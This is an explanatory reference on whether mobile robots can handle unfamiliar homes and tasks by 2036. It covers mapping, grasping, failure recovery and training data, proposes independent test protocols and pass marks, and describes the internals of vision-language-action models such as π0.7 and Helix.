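# Mobile Robots in Unfamiliar Situations: Prospects to 2036 and the Tests That Would Show Success

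## What a robot needs in order to act in an unfamiliar place

A mobile robot is a machine that moves itself through its surroundings on wheels, legs, rotors or propellers, with or without arms. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, camera drones and walking humanoids. Mobile robots are newer than industrial robots, which are typically arms fixed to a factory floor. Industry has close to four million robots in operation, according to *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of the field by the Geneva foundation GESDA, but moving robots out of factories has proved difficult.

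Factories suit robots because engineers arrange the factory around them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes production lines designed to prevent surprises, with human supervisors to handle the rare ones that still occur. It defines autonomy as a robot's ability to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance.

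A robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper might be asked to put the dirty cups in the dishwasher in a flat it has never entered. This is a *mobile manipulation* task, in which the robot must both move through a space and handle objects in it. The flat is *unseen*, meaning that it appears nowhere in the data used to train or adjust the robot. The cups or the whole errand may be unseen too, and a robot can cope with one kind of unfamiliarity but not another. Keeping up performance across such changes is usually called *generalisation*.

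In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues divide the robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. The robot turns sensor readings into a description of what is nearby, combines these descriptions over time to estimate where it is and what surrounds it, chooses what to do, and turns that choice into motion. The motion changes what the sensors record, and the cycle repeats. In practice, these steps run at the same time but at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the software looks for objects in about 30 camera frames a second, updates its 3D map about twice a second, plans a path ten times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second.

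### Mapping the flat

The cups are somewhere in rooms for which the robot has no map. It can track its own position by counting wheel turns. If it drives at speed V in direction θ for a short time Δt, its position along one axis changes from x to

x + V·cos(θ)·Δt + ε

where ε is a small error, from a slipping wheel for instance. The errors add up. A heading that is wrong by a single degree puts the robot almost 9 cm off course after five metres.

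The standard solution is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the robot builds a map while working out its position on it. The robot detects features such as the corners of furniture and measures its position relative to them. As *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) explains, it then uses the map to correct its estimated path when it returns to a place it has already visited. A false match does more harm than a missed one because it distorts the whole map, so designers often set the software to reject doubtful matches.

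A person can shorten the mapping by filming the place first. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that fetches and drops objects in homes, starting from a phone video of each room that takes less than a minute to film. The map isn't updated after filming, so if the owner later moves a cup from the table to the windowsill, the robot still drives to the table.

### Finding the cups, and which of them are dirty

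OK-Robot can look for objects described in ordinary words, whereas older robots could find only the objects on a list written by their programmers. Its software divides the flat into 5 cm cubes and gives each occupied cube a string of numbers that summarises what the camera recorded there. It then converts the request into the same kind of numbers and picks the cube that matches best. The method needs no training in the new flat, but small changes in wording can make it fail. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the request "grey eye glass box" did not find the right object, but "grey eyeglass box" did.

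Robots have trouble detecting some objects, whatever name is used for them. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) reports that its household agent tended to miss a small knife in a steel sink of the same colour, and also missed objects absent from its training. Robots commonly use depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the picture, but these give faulty readings for transparent objects such as drinking glasses.

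Then the robot has to tell dirty cups from clean ones. The coffee ring is usually at the bottom of the cup, where a camera looking from the side can't see it, so the robot may have to move its camera above the rim. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) presents a system that chooses further viewpoints when one picture isn't enough to answer a question. A cup half full of cold tea may be dirty, or its owner may be coming back for it, and the robot can't tell which from any viewpoint.

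### Working out the steps

The instruction "Put the dirty cups in the dishwasher" leaves out most of what the robot must do. A robot with one gripper has to open the door and pull out the rack before it picks up a cup, or it will have to find somewhere to put the cup down first. *MobiAgent* (2026) gives its planning software rules of this sort. The software must check that the object is available and the target is within reach, put down one object before taking the next, and carry out only the first step of the plan. After a failure, it makes a new plan based on the current scene.

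On longer tasks, a robot also needs to keep track of its progress. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, examined failed attempts at kitchen chores in simulation. They found that the planner often had the skills it needed but used them on the wrong object or at the wrong stage, after an early action had changed the scene and the plan no longer fitted.

A robot loading a dishwasher may need a different plan in a new flat. The dishwasher may hold clean plates that somebody has to unload first, or the household may wash its good glasses by hand. *π0.5* (2025), a post by the robot software company Physical Intelligence, distinguishes knowing how to handle objects, such as that a plate is best held by its edge, from knowing where things belong, and says that a robot in a new home needs both.

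Even the completion of a task takes some care to define. *BiGym* (2024), a set of simulated household tasks, counts cups as loaded in the dishwasher when every cup touches the middle tray and the gripper has let go. By that wording, a cup placed upright would pass, even though it would fill with dirty water.

### Crossing a room and grasping a glass

A robot driving to the kitchen has considerable room for error. OK-Robot plans its route on a grid of 10 cm squares and keeps its centre at least 20 cm from anything solid. An 80 cm doorway therefore leaves a 40 cm strip for its centre, and a robot steering down the middle can be several centimetres off without touching the frame. Wang and colleagues add a 10 cm margin around every obstacle. If the robot drifts, it can measure again and steer back.

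A robot must also stop in the right spot. Most systems, according to *Visibility-Aware Mobile Grasping in Dynamic Environments* (2026), drive with the arm tucked in, park, and only then plan the arm's movement from a fixed base, so where they park determines what the arm can reach. OK-Robot scores each possible spot by adding its distance from the object, a penalty for being too close to the object and a penalty for being near obstacles, then picks the spot with the lowest total. Each penalty has eight times the weight of the distance. Clutter makes the choice harder. Many robots that learned to handle objects will touch only those that belong to the task, according to *MessyNav* (2026), so they drive round a laundry basket in front of the dishwasher even when moving it would be the obvious thing to do.

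Grasping the glass requires more precision than passing through the doorway. If the gripper opens to 10 cm and the glass is 8 cm wide, each finger has 1 cm to spare, so an error that was harmless in the doorway can knock the glass over. That error can combine mistakes in the robot's estimate of its own position, the camera's measurement of the glass, and the alignment between camera and arm, which Liu and colleagues found could slip during long use in homes. Their robot therefore approaches in stages, pausing 20, 8 and 4 cm short of the target. It is also designed to favor grasping from the side, because a grasp from above needs better alignment.

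Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it (Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*). The grip depends on friction, which varies with microscopic differences in the surface, and on tiny deformations of the glass and fingertip. Cameras measure neither well. A person feels a wet glass start to slip and squeezes harder, but according to GESDA, robots' sense of touch still cannot give the precise feedback that soft and delicate objects require.

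Soft things change shape when the robot touches them. A dishcloth draped over a cup has no fixed outline to aim at, and pulling the cloth away may drag the cup with it. The camera does not record the back of a cup, or a cup hidden behind a saucepan, so the robot must either guess what is there or move something to find out.

*The First WARA Robotics Mobile Manipulation Challenge* (2025) shows how contest organisers rank these difficulties. Teams had to load laboratory plasticware into a dishwasher tray. The easiest version used identical opaque items with printed codes, in a space small enough for a stationary robot. The hardest used a mixture of transparent items, in a space so large that the robot had to drive.

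### Noticing failure and trying again

A robot can close its gripper without picking anything up. One way to catch this mistake is to specify, for each action, the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that should follow. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, for example, a grasp requires the object to be in view and the hand to be empty. If the expected effect is missing, the gripper may have slipped or a person may have moved the object. *BINDER* (2025) also reports failures from its own trials in which the robot did not detect the object on arrival, found no workable grasp, or hit something on the way.

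The remedies can be very simple. The robot in *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tries again when it senses that a grasp has failed. If it cannot find the object, it backs up 2 cm and looks again. Before reaching, it rechecks its position and adjusts it to stand 45 cm away. An operator steps in when a failure would otherwise end the mission.

Such small habits matter because failures compound across stages. OK-Robot had no means of noticing failure, so an error in finding, grasping or dropping an object ended the attempt. A robot that succeeded at each of these three stages 80% of the time would complete 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its attempts. One retry at each stage would raise the success rate of each to 96% and the overall rate to about 88%. The chance of moving six cups in a row without a failure would be about 2% without retries and 48% with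 them. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they overstate the benefit of retries because they assume that the robot notices each failure, that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the first try didn't break the cup.

### Writing the rules by hand

For decades engineers wrote separate software for each of these steps. One module found objects, another tracked the robot's position, a third planned its path and a fourth drove the motors. They wrote each module by hand, using physical models of the robot and its workplace and lists of what to do in each case. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019) describes a university team that used separate components for perception and handling in a competition task, clearing a dinner table and putting the dishes in a dishwasher.

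The approach lets engineers test, repair or replace each module separately. It works best where they can supply an accurate map and keep every object in its place, as in a factory. In an unfamiliar flat they can do neither, and no programmer can list in advance every cup, cupboard and bad parking place that the robot will meet.

### Learning from examples, simulation and reward

The newer way replaces some or all of the rules with a *model*, which here means a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. The model takes in camera images and often a written instruction, and puts out, for example, arm movements. Training means adjusting the numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples, called the *training data*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular task or place. If a robot has been fine-tuned on recordings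 from a flat, that flat no longer counts as unseen when the robot is tested there.

Many of the examples come from *demonstrations*, recordings of a task done properly. Usually a person steers the robot through the task by remote control, known as teleoperation, while the system records video and the position of every motor. The model then learns to produce the movement that the person made in each situation. Gammelli and colleagues explain that plain copying is weak because small mistakes carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger ones. People can reduce the problem by watching the trained robot and recording the right action for the situations it gets into. Another possibility is to infer the purpose behind the demonstrations. In the textbook's example, a car that copies a driver's turns has none to copy at a new junction, but one that has learned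 the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still choose a route.

A *simulation* is a computer program that calculates what would happen to a virtual robot in a virtual place. It supplies examples without wearing out a machine, and its designers can produce a thousand kitchens by changing the furniture. Goldberg considers it a good source of data for robots that fly or walk, but unreliable for handling objects, because a small error in contact or friction produces a grasp that looks realistic but fails on a real glass.

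In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, without anyone showing it the movements. The designer writes a rule that awards points, such as one for each cup in the rack and minus ten for a breakage, and the robot tries many variations and keeps what scores well. This method suits simulation, where a robot can drop ten thousand glasses without breaking a real one. The designer still has to write a rule that rewards the right thing, which can be difficult. The rule above, for example, would also award a point for a cup placed upright in the rack, where it can't drain.

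### Why data on physical action are scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there was no comparable store of robot movements. Goldberg estimated in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot demonstrations reported by then contained about one year of data.

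Online video is a large but incomplete source of training data for robots. YouTube alone holds some 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking and folding laundry. But a video does not record how far each joint moved or how hard the fingers pressed, and recovering precise 3D motion from flat pictures is an unsolved problem. Recording real robots takes staff and equipment, and the data suits the robot that produced it better than it suits other robots. Varied data is also scarce. A welding robot, for example, works around the clock but repeats nearly the same motion each time.

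Goldberg remarks that at the current rate of data collection a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. This forecast assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model and that collection never speeds up, and both assumptions are doubtful. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, it would take five. Goldberg advises combining learned models with older engineering methods and putting robots to work on narrow jobs such as sorting parcels, where they can gather data while doing paid work. He has a stake in this advice because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which builds parcel-sorting machines on this plan. GESDA recommends a similar mixture but borrows his phrase "Good Old-Fashioned Engineering" for it, so its recommendation is more an endorsement of his view than independent evidence.

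## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose someone predicts that within ten years robots will be able to process and analyse information about new scenarios. On one reading, this came true long ago. Many robot vacuum cleaners can map a flat they have never entered and use the map to plan their cleaning. The flat is a new scenario, and turning sensor readings into a map is processing information. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes cleaning and lawn-mowing robots as ubiquitous "despite limited and narrow capabilities".

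On the strictest reading, "new scenarios" means any scenario at all, and no machine will meet that standard, nor would a person. Most people who walked into a chemical plant's control room during an alarm would not know which valve to close.

The words "process and analyse" also make the claim harder to test, because they refer to events inside the robot, and an observer can check only what the robot reports and does. A testable claim therefore has to state which results count as success, what must be new to the robot, and a date. The claim here is true if at least one model of mobile robot passes the test by the end of 2036, regardless of how many people own one.

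### What can be new to a robot

The place, the objects, the task, the wording of the instruction and the robot's own body can all be new, and something unexpected can happen partway through the task.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes by what they affect. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", change one thing about it, and ask whether this alters the camera's picture (visual), the instruction (semantic) or the movements an expert would make (behavioural). A table of a different colour changes only the picture, for example, while a heavier carrot that looks the same changes only the movements. Some changes affect two or all three, and the taxonomy lists 22 types in total.

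Swapping the carrot for a courgette changes all three, since the courgette looks different, has a different name and needs a different grip. This is novelty of object. Many company claims concern only this kind, including the statement in Figure's *Helix* that its humanoid robot could handle thousands of new objects without further training. A robot could do that at one familiar table and still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

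An instruction can be worded in a new way without changing the movements it requires. "Put the orange object on the plate" calls for the same action as "put carrot on plate", but the robot has to connect the colour with the carrot. A request for "something I can use to clean up this mess" is harder because it names no object.

A new place differs from the training environments in many ways at once, including the light, the height of the worktop, the clutter and the colour of the floor. Gao and colleagues study one change at a time, which helps them find the cause of a failure, but a robot in a stranger's home has to cope with all these changes together. A robot may also have a map of a place that is new to it. eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* reports that Memo, a wheeled home robot made by the company Sunday, can work in a holiday rental it has never seen, "using a 3D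 map". Someone or something has to make that map before the robot starts its chores.

Novelty of task is the hardest to define. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), a simulated test of robot arms, distinguishes a skill, such as putting or opening, from a task, which is a skill applied to a particular object in a particular scene. By that definition, a robot that has learned to put away blue cups performs a new task when it puts away a red one. This suits the paper's purpose, but it would let a company advertise "thousands of new tasks" when only the objects were new. From here on, a task counts as new only if the robot's training included no examples of that chore with any object. Watering plants, for example, is a new task for a robot that has learned to load dishwashers but was never trained to water plants.

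The robot's body can also change when engineers move the same software to a different arm or when a part breaks. Rivière and Denain report that software from the company SkildAI adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs.

The surroundings can also change while the robot is working. The trade site humanoid.guide reports in *Sunday Declares Laundry “Solved”* (2026) that Sunday's tests of Memo included clothes knocked to the floor mid-fold and a child playing with Lego next to the robot. The 22 types in the taxonomy leave out such events because Gao and colleagues compare conditions at the start of a task.

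A robot that copes with one of these changes may fail at another. Gao and colleagues tested three openly available models on four simple tasks and 55 altered versions of them, in 885 trials. Models that did well on one visual change tended to do well on others (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). Across different categories of change, the average correlation was 0.02, or almost none. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only three models and five trials per condition, but they don't support the common assumption that a robot that can cope with new wallpaper will also follow a new instruction.

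### Three versions of the claim

**Version 1: explore and report.** The robot explores a place for which it has no map, finds the things that someone has named and reports correctly on what it sees. After a flood in a school, for instance, it might have to find the boiler and the electrical cabinet and say whether the water has reached either. It doesn't have to touch anything. A robot vacuum fails this version because its floor plan doesn't show whether water has reached the boiler.

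**Version 2: familiar chores in unfamiliar places.** The robot does chores that it learned in training, but in unseen places and with unseen objects. In September 2026, for example, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes and was "doing tasks without any new training" (Adcock (2026)). The robots had already been trained elsewhere to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains. The homes and objects were new to them, but a reader could easily take Adcock's phrase to mean that the chores were too.

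**Version 3: unfamiliar tasks, and the judgement to choose them.** The robot does tasks that it did not learn in training, in unseen places, and decides for itself what the situation requires. Suppose a tester says, "Someone dropped a jar in the kitchen, please deal with it." If the jar is plastic and unbroken, the robot should pick it up. If it is a broken glass jar that was full of honey, the robot has to collect the splinters before it wipes the floor. A tester can check for judgement by giving the same instruction in both scenes and requiring the right response in each. A robot with one fixed routine for dropped jars would get one of them wrong. Some scenes should require the robot to do nothing or ask a question, as with the half-full cup of tea whose owner may be coming back.

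These versions aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. A laundry robot that relies on a map made by its owner could pass Version 2 and fail Version 1. None of them requires the robot to cope with a new body, since a buyer gets one particular machine and the tester should test that machine. All three should include unexpected events. The tester might shut a door that the robot has already driven through, or move the laundry basket while the robot's camera points elsewhere.

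### Proposed pass marks

The pass marks below are this reference's own proposals. No standards body has adopted them, though several have precedents in published tests.

| | Version 1: explore and report | Version 2: familiar chores | Version 3: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | Everything named is found or correctly reported missing, and every answer is right | The whole chore is finished | The robot chooses a suitable action and finishes it |
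| Success rate | 90% if a person checks the report, 99% if nobody does | 90% for supervised household use, 99% for unsupervised work | 90% for supervised household use, 99% for unsupervised work |
| Unseen places | 30 for the 90% mark, 150 for the 99% mark | 30 or 150, likewise | 30 or 150, likewise |
| Human help during a task | None | None | One spoken question to the householder |
| Time limit | 5 times as long as a person new to the place | 10 times as long | 10 times as long |
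| Secret until the test | The place, the things to find and the questions | The homes, the objects and their starting positions | All of these and the tasks |
| Who runs the test | An outside body | An outside body | An outside body |

**Whole tasks.** Sedlacek and colleagues give credit for partial progress. Their score for putting an object somewhere has five equal stages: reaching it, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the target and getting it inside. Such scores help researchers see where a robot goes wrong, but they mislead householders, because a robot that carries a glass to the dishwasher and drops it beside the rack scores 0.8. Figure used a stricter rule in its 30 homes. The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) that the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket and got no credit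 unless it put them all away. In Version 1, a robot could earn similarly misleading credit by claiming to have found everything on the list, so the list should include some things that aren't there.

Rivière and Denain judge that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, even at a price of about $20,000. For warehouse picking they require more than 99%, and the roboticists they interviewed said that warehouse robots already reach it. If a household gives its robot three chores a day, a 90% success rate means about two failures a week and a 99% rate about one a month. Figure's robot completed 56% of its trials, according to Market Business News. At that rate, the same household would see more than one failure a day.

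Two failures a week may be tolerable if somebody is home to stop the robot and pick up the towels. In an empty home, a small failure such as a tap left running can go uncorrected for hours and get worse, which is why the mark is higher for unsupervised work. A percentage also counts a crumpled towel and a kitchen fire equally, so an injury, a fire or a flood should end the test whatever the score.

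**Number of places.** A hundred successful attempts in one flat show mainly that the robot can work in that flat. Suppose a robot is useless in one home in ten, perhaps because it can't cope with dark floors. A test in five randomly chosen homes would miss all the bad ones 59% of the time, and a test in 30 would miss them about 4% of the time. Testing for 99% success takes more homes, because a robot that is useless in just one home in 50 can succeed at most 98% of the time. A test in 30 homes would miss that flaw more than half the time, and a test in 150 would miss it about 5% of the time. This is expensive, but companies already gather data at that scale. Sunday pays people to record their movements in some 500 homes, according to humanoid.guide.

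The homes also have to differ from one another. Figure rented all 30 of its homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and these probably contain less clutter than homes where families live.

**Human help.** "Supervised" means that a person is close enough to stop the robot. The attempt fails if that person stops the robot, steers it or moves something out of its way. Figure applied a similar rule, according to Infobae, and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. Remote help must also count as a failure, because otherwise a robot could pass Version 3 by relying on a person's judgement. Market Business News reports that buyers of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

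Version 3 allows one question because asking is sometimes right. A person tidying a hall, for example, would ask before throwing out an unlabelled box. But without a limit, a robot could ask about every step and leave the householder to make every decision.

The test needs a time limit, because without one a robot could pass by trying the same grasp fifty times. For folding laundry, Rivière and Denain allow a robot up to ten times as long as an average person, since the owner can do something else meanwhile. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo took a mean of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, so a basket of ten would take it about 23 minutes. If a person needs two and a half minutes for the same basket, the limit is 25 minutes and Memo just meets it.

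Figure set fixed time limits, such as three minutes per towel. Nobody can set a limit in advance for a task that is still secret, so the tester should base it on the time taken by a person who, like the robot, has never been in the home. Version 1 has a tighter limit because the robot mostly has to drive and look, and because somebody is probably waiting for its report. Newcomers are also a useful check on Version 3, because if several of them disagree about what a scene requires, the scene is a poor test and the tester should drop it.

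**Secrecy.** The test tasks should be kept secret, because companies can train for public ones. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a public set of challenge tasks describes how quickly companies beat it. He had expected some of the tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to need a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone. He says the method is to train a model on hundreds of demonstrations of the task. Rivière and Denain add that the company gathered less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks, and that its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. This is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the robots can do tasks they haven't trained for.

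In Version 2 the chores can be public, because the robot is supposed to have learned them. The tester keeps the homes, the objects and their starting positions secret. Otherwise a company could rehearse with the same towels on the same bed.

An outside body should pick the test homes, hold a copy of the software so that nobody can alter it between homes, and publish the result whatever it is. Developers usually measure their own robots. Humanoid.guide objects that Sunday produced every figure for its robot Memo, in homes and on a kind of task that Sunday chose. This doesn't imply dishonesty, but a company naturally picks homes where its robot has room to move, and if it runs the test several times, it can publish the best run.

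The body must also be independent of all entrants. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, a shared ranking for which volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs. Some competing teams volunteered as assessors but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

### Rewriting "works in any home"

In July 2026, the company Sunday made a typical claim, which humanoid.guide quotes as "any skill that is mastered in our lab can be transferred to your home." No result could refute this as worded. If its robot Memo failed to vacuum a particular flat, the company could answer that it hadn't yet mastered vacuuming, or that it could still transfer the skill with more work.

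Sunday's technical account is much more careful. It proposes a standard called a Solve, which requires a company to state how well the robot performs, over what range of conditions, and how much extra data or adjustment each new home needs. For laundry, the range covers nine types of garment in sizes from XXS to 8XL and excludes socks and underwear. New homes require no extra data. Memo folded and stacked 778 garments in 785 attempts, a success rate of 99.1%, using one unchanged version of the software. The company's own staff graded every attempt under rules it had set beforehand.

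Two gaps remain between that result and the claim about any skill. First, Sunday measured success per garment, but a household needs the whole basket folded. If each fold succeeds 99.1% of the time and failures are independent, Memo would finish a basket of ten without a failure about 91% of the time and a basket of twenty about 83% of the time. It would therefore meet the 90% mark only with the smaller basket.

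Second, all the figures are for laundry. Sunday showed that its model could learn a new folding technique from a single demonstration, but it tried only four techniques, each on one garment that was new to the model. Sunday says it has not yet held vacuuming, tidying toys or making coffee to the Solve standard.

A version that a test could refute might read as follows:

> By the end of 2027, a Memo robot will complete at least 90% of its chores in 30 homes that it has never entered. An outside tester will choose the homes at random from a pool of volunteers in several cities, and will choose three chores at random from a list of ten that Sunday says its robot has mastered. A chore is a whole job, such as folding every garment in a basket of ten. The training data will not include the homes or the objects, and the software will not change during the test. A chore counts as a failure if anyone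 helps the robot, in person or remotely, or if the robot takes more than ten times as long as a person new to the home would. The tester will publish the results for every home.

The lottery makes the word "any" testable. Sunday can leave a skill off the list, but it can't claim the skill and then avoid the test. Drawing homes at random makes "your home" testable too. If Memo completed 70% of its chores over a large enough number of attempts, the claim would be false, and Sunday could not blame unusual homes, because it had agreed to the pool of homes in advance.

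## How current robots interpret a new scene and choose actions

A test like the one proposed for Memo would show whether a robot can finish its chores in a strange home, but not why it failed. The cause is usually in the software that turns camera images into movement. In many of the newest household robots, the main part of this software is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. Engineers add other parts, such as a planner, a balance controller, a network that predicts future images, or a memory, and each helps with some kinds of novelty more than others.

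### Inside a vision-language-action model

Physical Intelligence released a model of this kind, π0.7, in April 2026. It has two connected networks with about five billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, in total (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*).

The larger network, called the backbone, has four billion parameters. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, a model that Google had trained on pictures and text, so the backbone could tell a cup from a bowl before it was trained on any robot data. Its inputs are a written prompt, the positions of the robot's joints and images from up to four cameras: one facing forwards, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear.

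The smaller network, the action expert, has 860 million parameters and uses the backbone's internal results to produce the movement commands. During training, the action expert's errors do not change the backbone. The backbone learns separately by predicting the same movements as a string of symbols, much as a language model predicts words. Physical Intelligence presents this method as a way to train on robot data without losing the knowledge the backbone gained from the internet.

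That knowledge should help most with new objects and new wording. Even if no robot recording shows a courgette, the backbone has probably been trained on labelled pictures of them. It can't learn how firmly to hold one from those pictures, so a robot may recognise an object and still drop it.

Another typical failure is that a model ignores its instructions and repeats what robots always did in similar scenes in its training data. In Physical Intelligence's recordings, for example, robots clearing a table put the rubbish in a bin and the dishes in a tub. The company's older models struggled when told to do the reverse. Its newer model, π0.7, did much better in the same tests, which the company ran itself.

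### Turning random numbers into a movement

A scene usually allows several good movements. One person steering a robot might reach round the left side of a vase to get a cup, and another might reach round the right. A model that learned the average of the two movements would drive the arm into the vase.

Ai and colleagues train π0.7 to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In symbols, they maximise the average of

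log π(a | o, C)

where a is a short sequence of commands, o is what the robot has recently observed, and C is the prompt. They can't compute this probability exactly, so the action expert learns by an approximate method called *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them, in a few steps, into one plausible movement.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, write out the calculation for a related model. Training takes a recorded movement a and a set of random numbers ε, and mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

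aₛ = (1 − s)·ε + s·a

The network receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the random numbers to the recorded movement, which is a − ε. Training reduces the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖ v(aₛ, s, o, C) − (a − ε) ‖²

where v is the network's prediction. Suppose that the recorded command for one joint is 30 degrees and the random number is −10. A quarter of the way along (s = 0.25), the mixture is 0, and the correct prediction is 40.

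When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim at. The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them in the direction the network predicts. π0.7 does this in five steps, each applying a fifth of the predicted change, so if the network predicted 40 each time, the joint command would go from −10 to −2, 6, 14, 22 and finally 30. With the vase, the first step may shift the movement only slightly to the left. The next prediction starts from there, where a left-hand route fits better, and by the last step the whole movement goes round the left side. Different random numbers might have sent it round the right.

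### One second of control

Most of the robots in Physical Intelligence's tests carry out 50 commands a second. Each time the π0.7 model runs, it produces 50 commands, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer set.

When the robot uses 25 commands from each set, π0.7 computes a full set from the current camera images, and the arm follows the first half of it for half a second. By then the software has taken new images and started computing a second set, and the arm follows the first half of that one for the next half second. The robot discards the second half of each set because those commands are based on older images.

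Computing a new set of commands takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest configuration and 127 in the most demanding one. The arm keeps moving and carries out about six more commands in 127 milliseconds, so the new set has to continue smoothly from commands the arm is already executing. Ai and colleagues prepared the model for this by simulating delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds, during training.

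The arrangement gives smooth motion but a slow response to surprises. If a cup starts to slip just after the cameras take their images, the robot may take half a second to capture new ones and another 0.13 seconds to compute a response. With 15 commands per set, the longest delay shortens to about 0.43 seconds, the time a glass takes to fall from a 90 cm worktop. These delays, calculated from the published timings, exclude the time the arm needs to move.

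### Steps, pictures and quality labels

The prompt for π0.7 can contain much more than the instruction. Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the model can work with whatever parts are available.

The first addition is a written *subtask*, such as "open the fridge door" for the instruction "clean the kitchen". Either a person or a second network built on the same design as π0.7 can write the subtasks. This should help with a new task when its steps are familiar. Ai and colleagues had a person talk the robot through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no robot data. They used the person's instructions to train the planning network to give the steps without help. The method fails when the planner picks the wrong step or when a step needs a movement the robot has never learned.

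The subtask "open the fridge door" also doesn't specify where the robot should hold the handle. The prompt can therefore include *subgoal images*, generated pictures of how the scene should soon look from the front camera and each wrist camera, for instance with the gripper closed round the handle. A separate 14-billion-parameter network generates them from the current camera images and the subtask. It makes new ones when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't changed.

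Physical Intelligence trained this image network partly on videos of people and general pictures and videos, so it can draw on scenes that no robot has visited. Its pictures should therefore help with new places and unusual instructions. Ai and colleagues found these pictures essential when they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge after collecting data only on moving it from the fridge to the microwave.

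Generating the pictures takes 1.25 seconds, even on four data-centre processors besides the one that runs π0.7. A home robot would probably have to reach such hardware over a network. With a four-second refresh, a picture is more than five seconds old when its replacement arrives. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the plan in the picture no longer matches the scene. The current camera images can correct this, but only if the model gives them enough weight. Ai and colleagues mixed generated pictures into the training data because a model trained only on real photographs might handle the flaws in generated ones poorly.

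The last addition is a set of *quality labels*. Most developers train their models on good demonstrations and throw away the rest. Physical Intelligence also used clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of its earlier models. Without labels, the model would learn a blend of good and bad folding. People therefore scored each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. Another label gave the recording's length. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a time at the fast end of the recorded range.

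Ai and colleagues tested whether this works by training eight models on laundry data. They trained one model with labels and one without on each of the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while those without labels could get worse. The experiment covers one task at one company, but the result matters because failures are easy to collect and show the robot in awkward positions that a skilled operator would never get into.

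Labels should therefore help with problems during a familiar task, such as a shirt sliding off the table. They are unlikely to help much with a new task, because a request for quality 5 has little meaning for a chore that nobody has recorded or scored.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

In π0.7, the large backbone has to process new images before the robot gets a new set of commands. Helix, the original model from the humanoid maker Figure, divides the work differently. A seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while an 80-million-parameter network, System 1, controls the upper body with 200 commands a second.

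System 2 sends System 1 a list of numbers, rather than written steps, that summarises what the robot should do. System 1 combines the latest list with fresh camera images and issues between 22 and 29 commands for each new list. If a person shifts a box as the robot reaches for it, System 1 can adjust the reach before System 2 has processed the change. Figure trained the two systems together, with a time lag between their inputs, because System 1 always works from slightly old guidance when the robot is running.

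This division should help the robot handle unexpected movement, while System 2 supplies knowledge about new objects. Figure reports that its robot picked up a toy cactus when asked for "the desert item". The typical weakness is that System 1 can competently carry out a wrong goal. If System 2 mistakes a clean cup for a dirty one, System 1 will still take it to the dishwasher.

A humanoid also has to stay upright. Lifting a pan shifts its balance, and each step changes what its hands can reach. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, System 0, which adjusts the joints 1,000 times a second to keep the body balanced and coordinated. System 1 now sets targets for the whole body, including the legs, and System 0 follows them.

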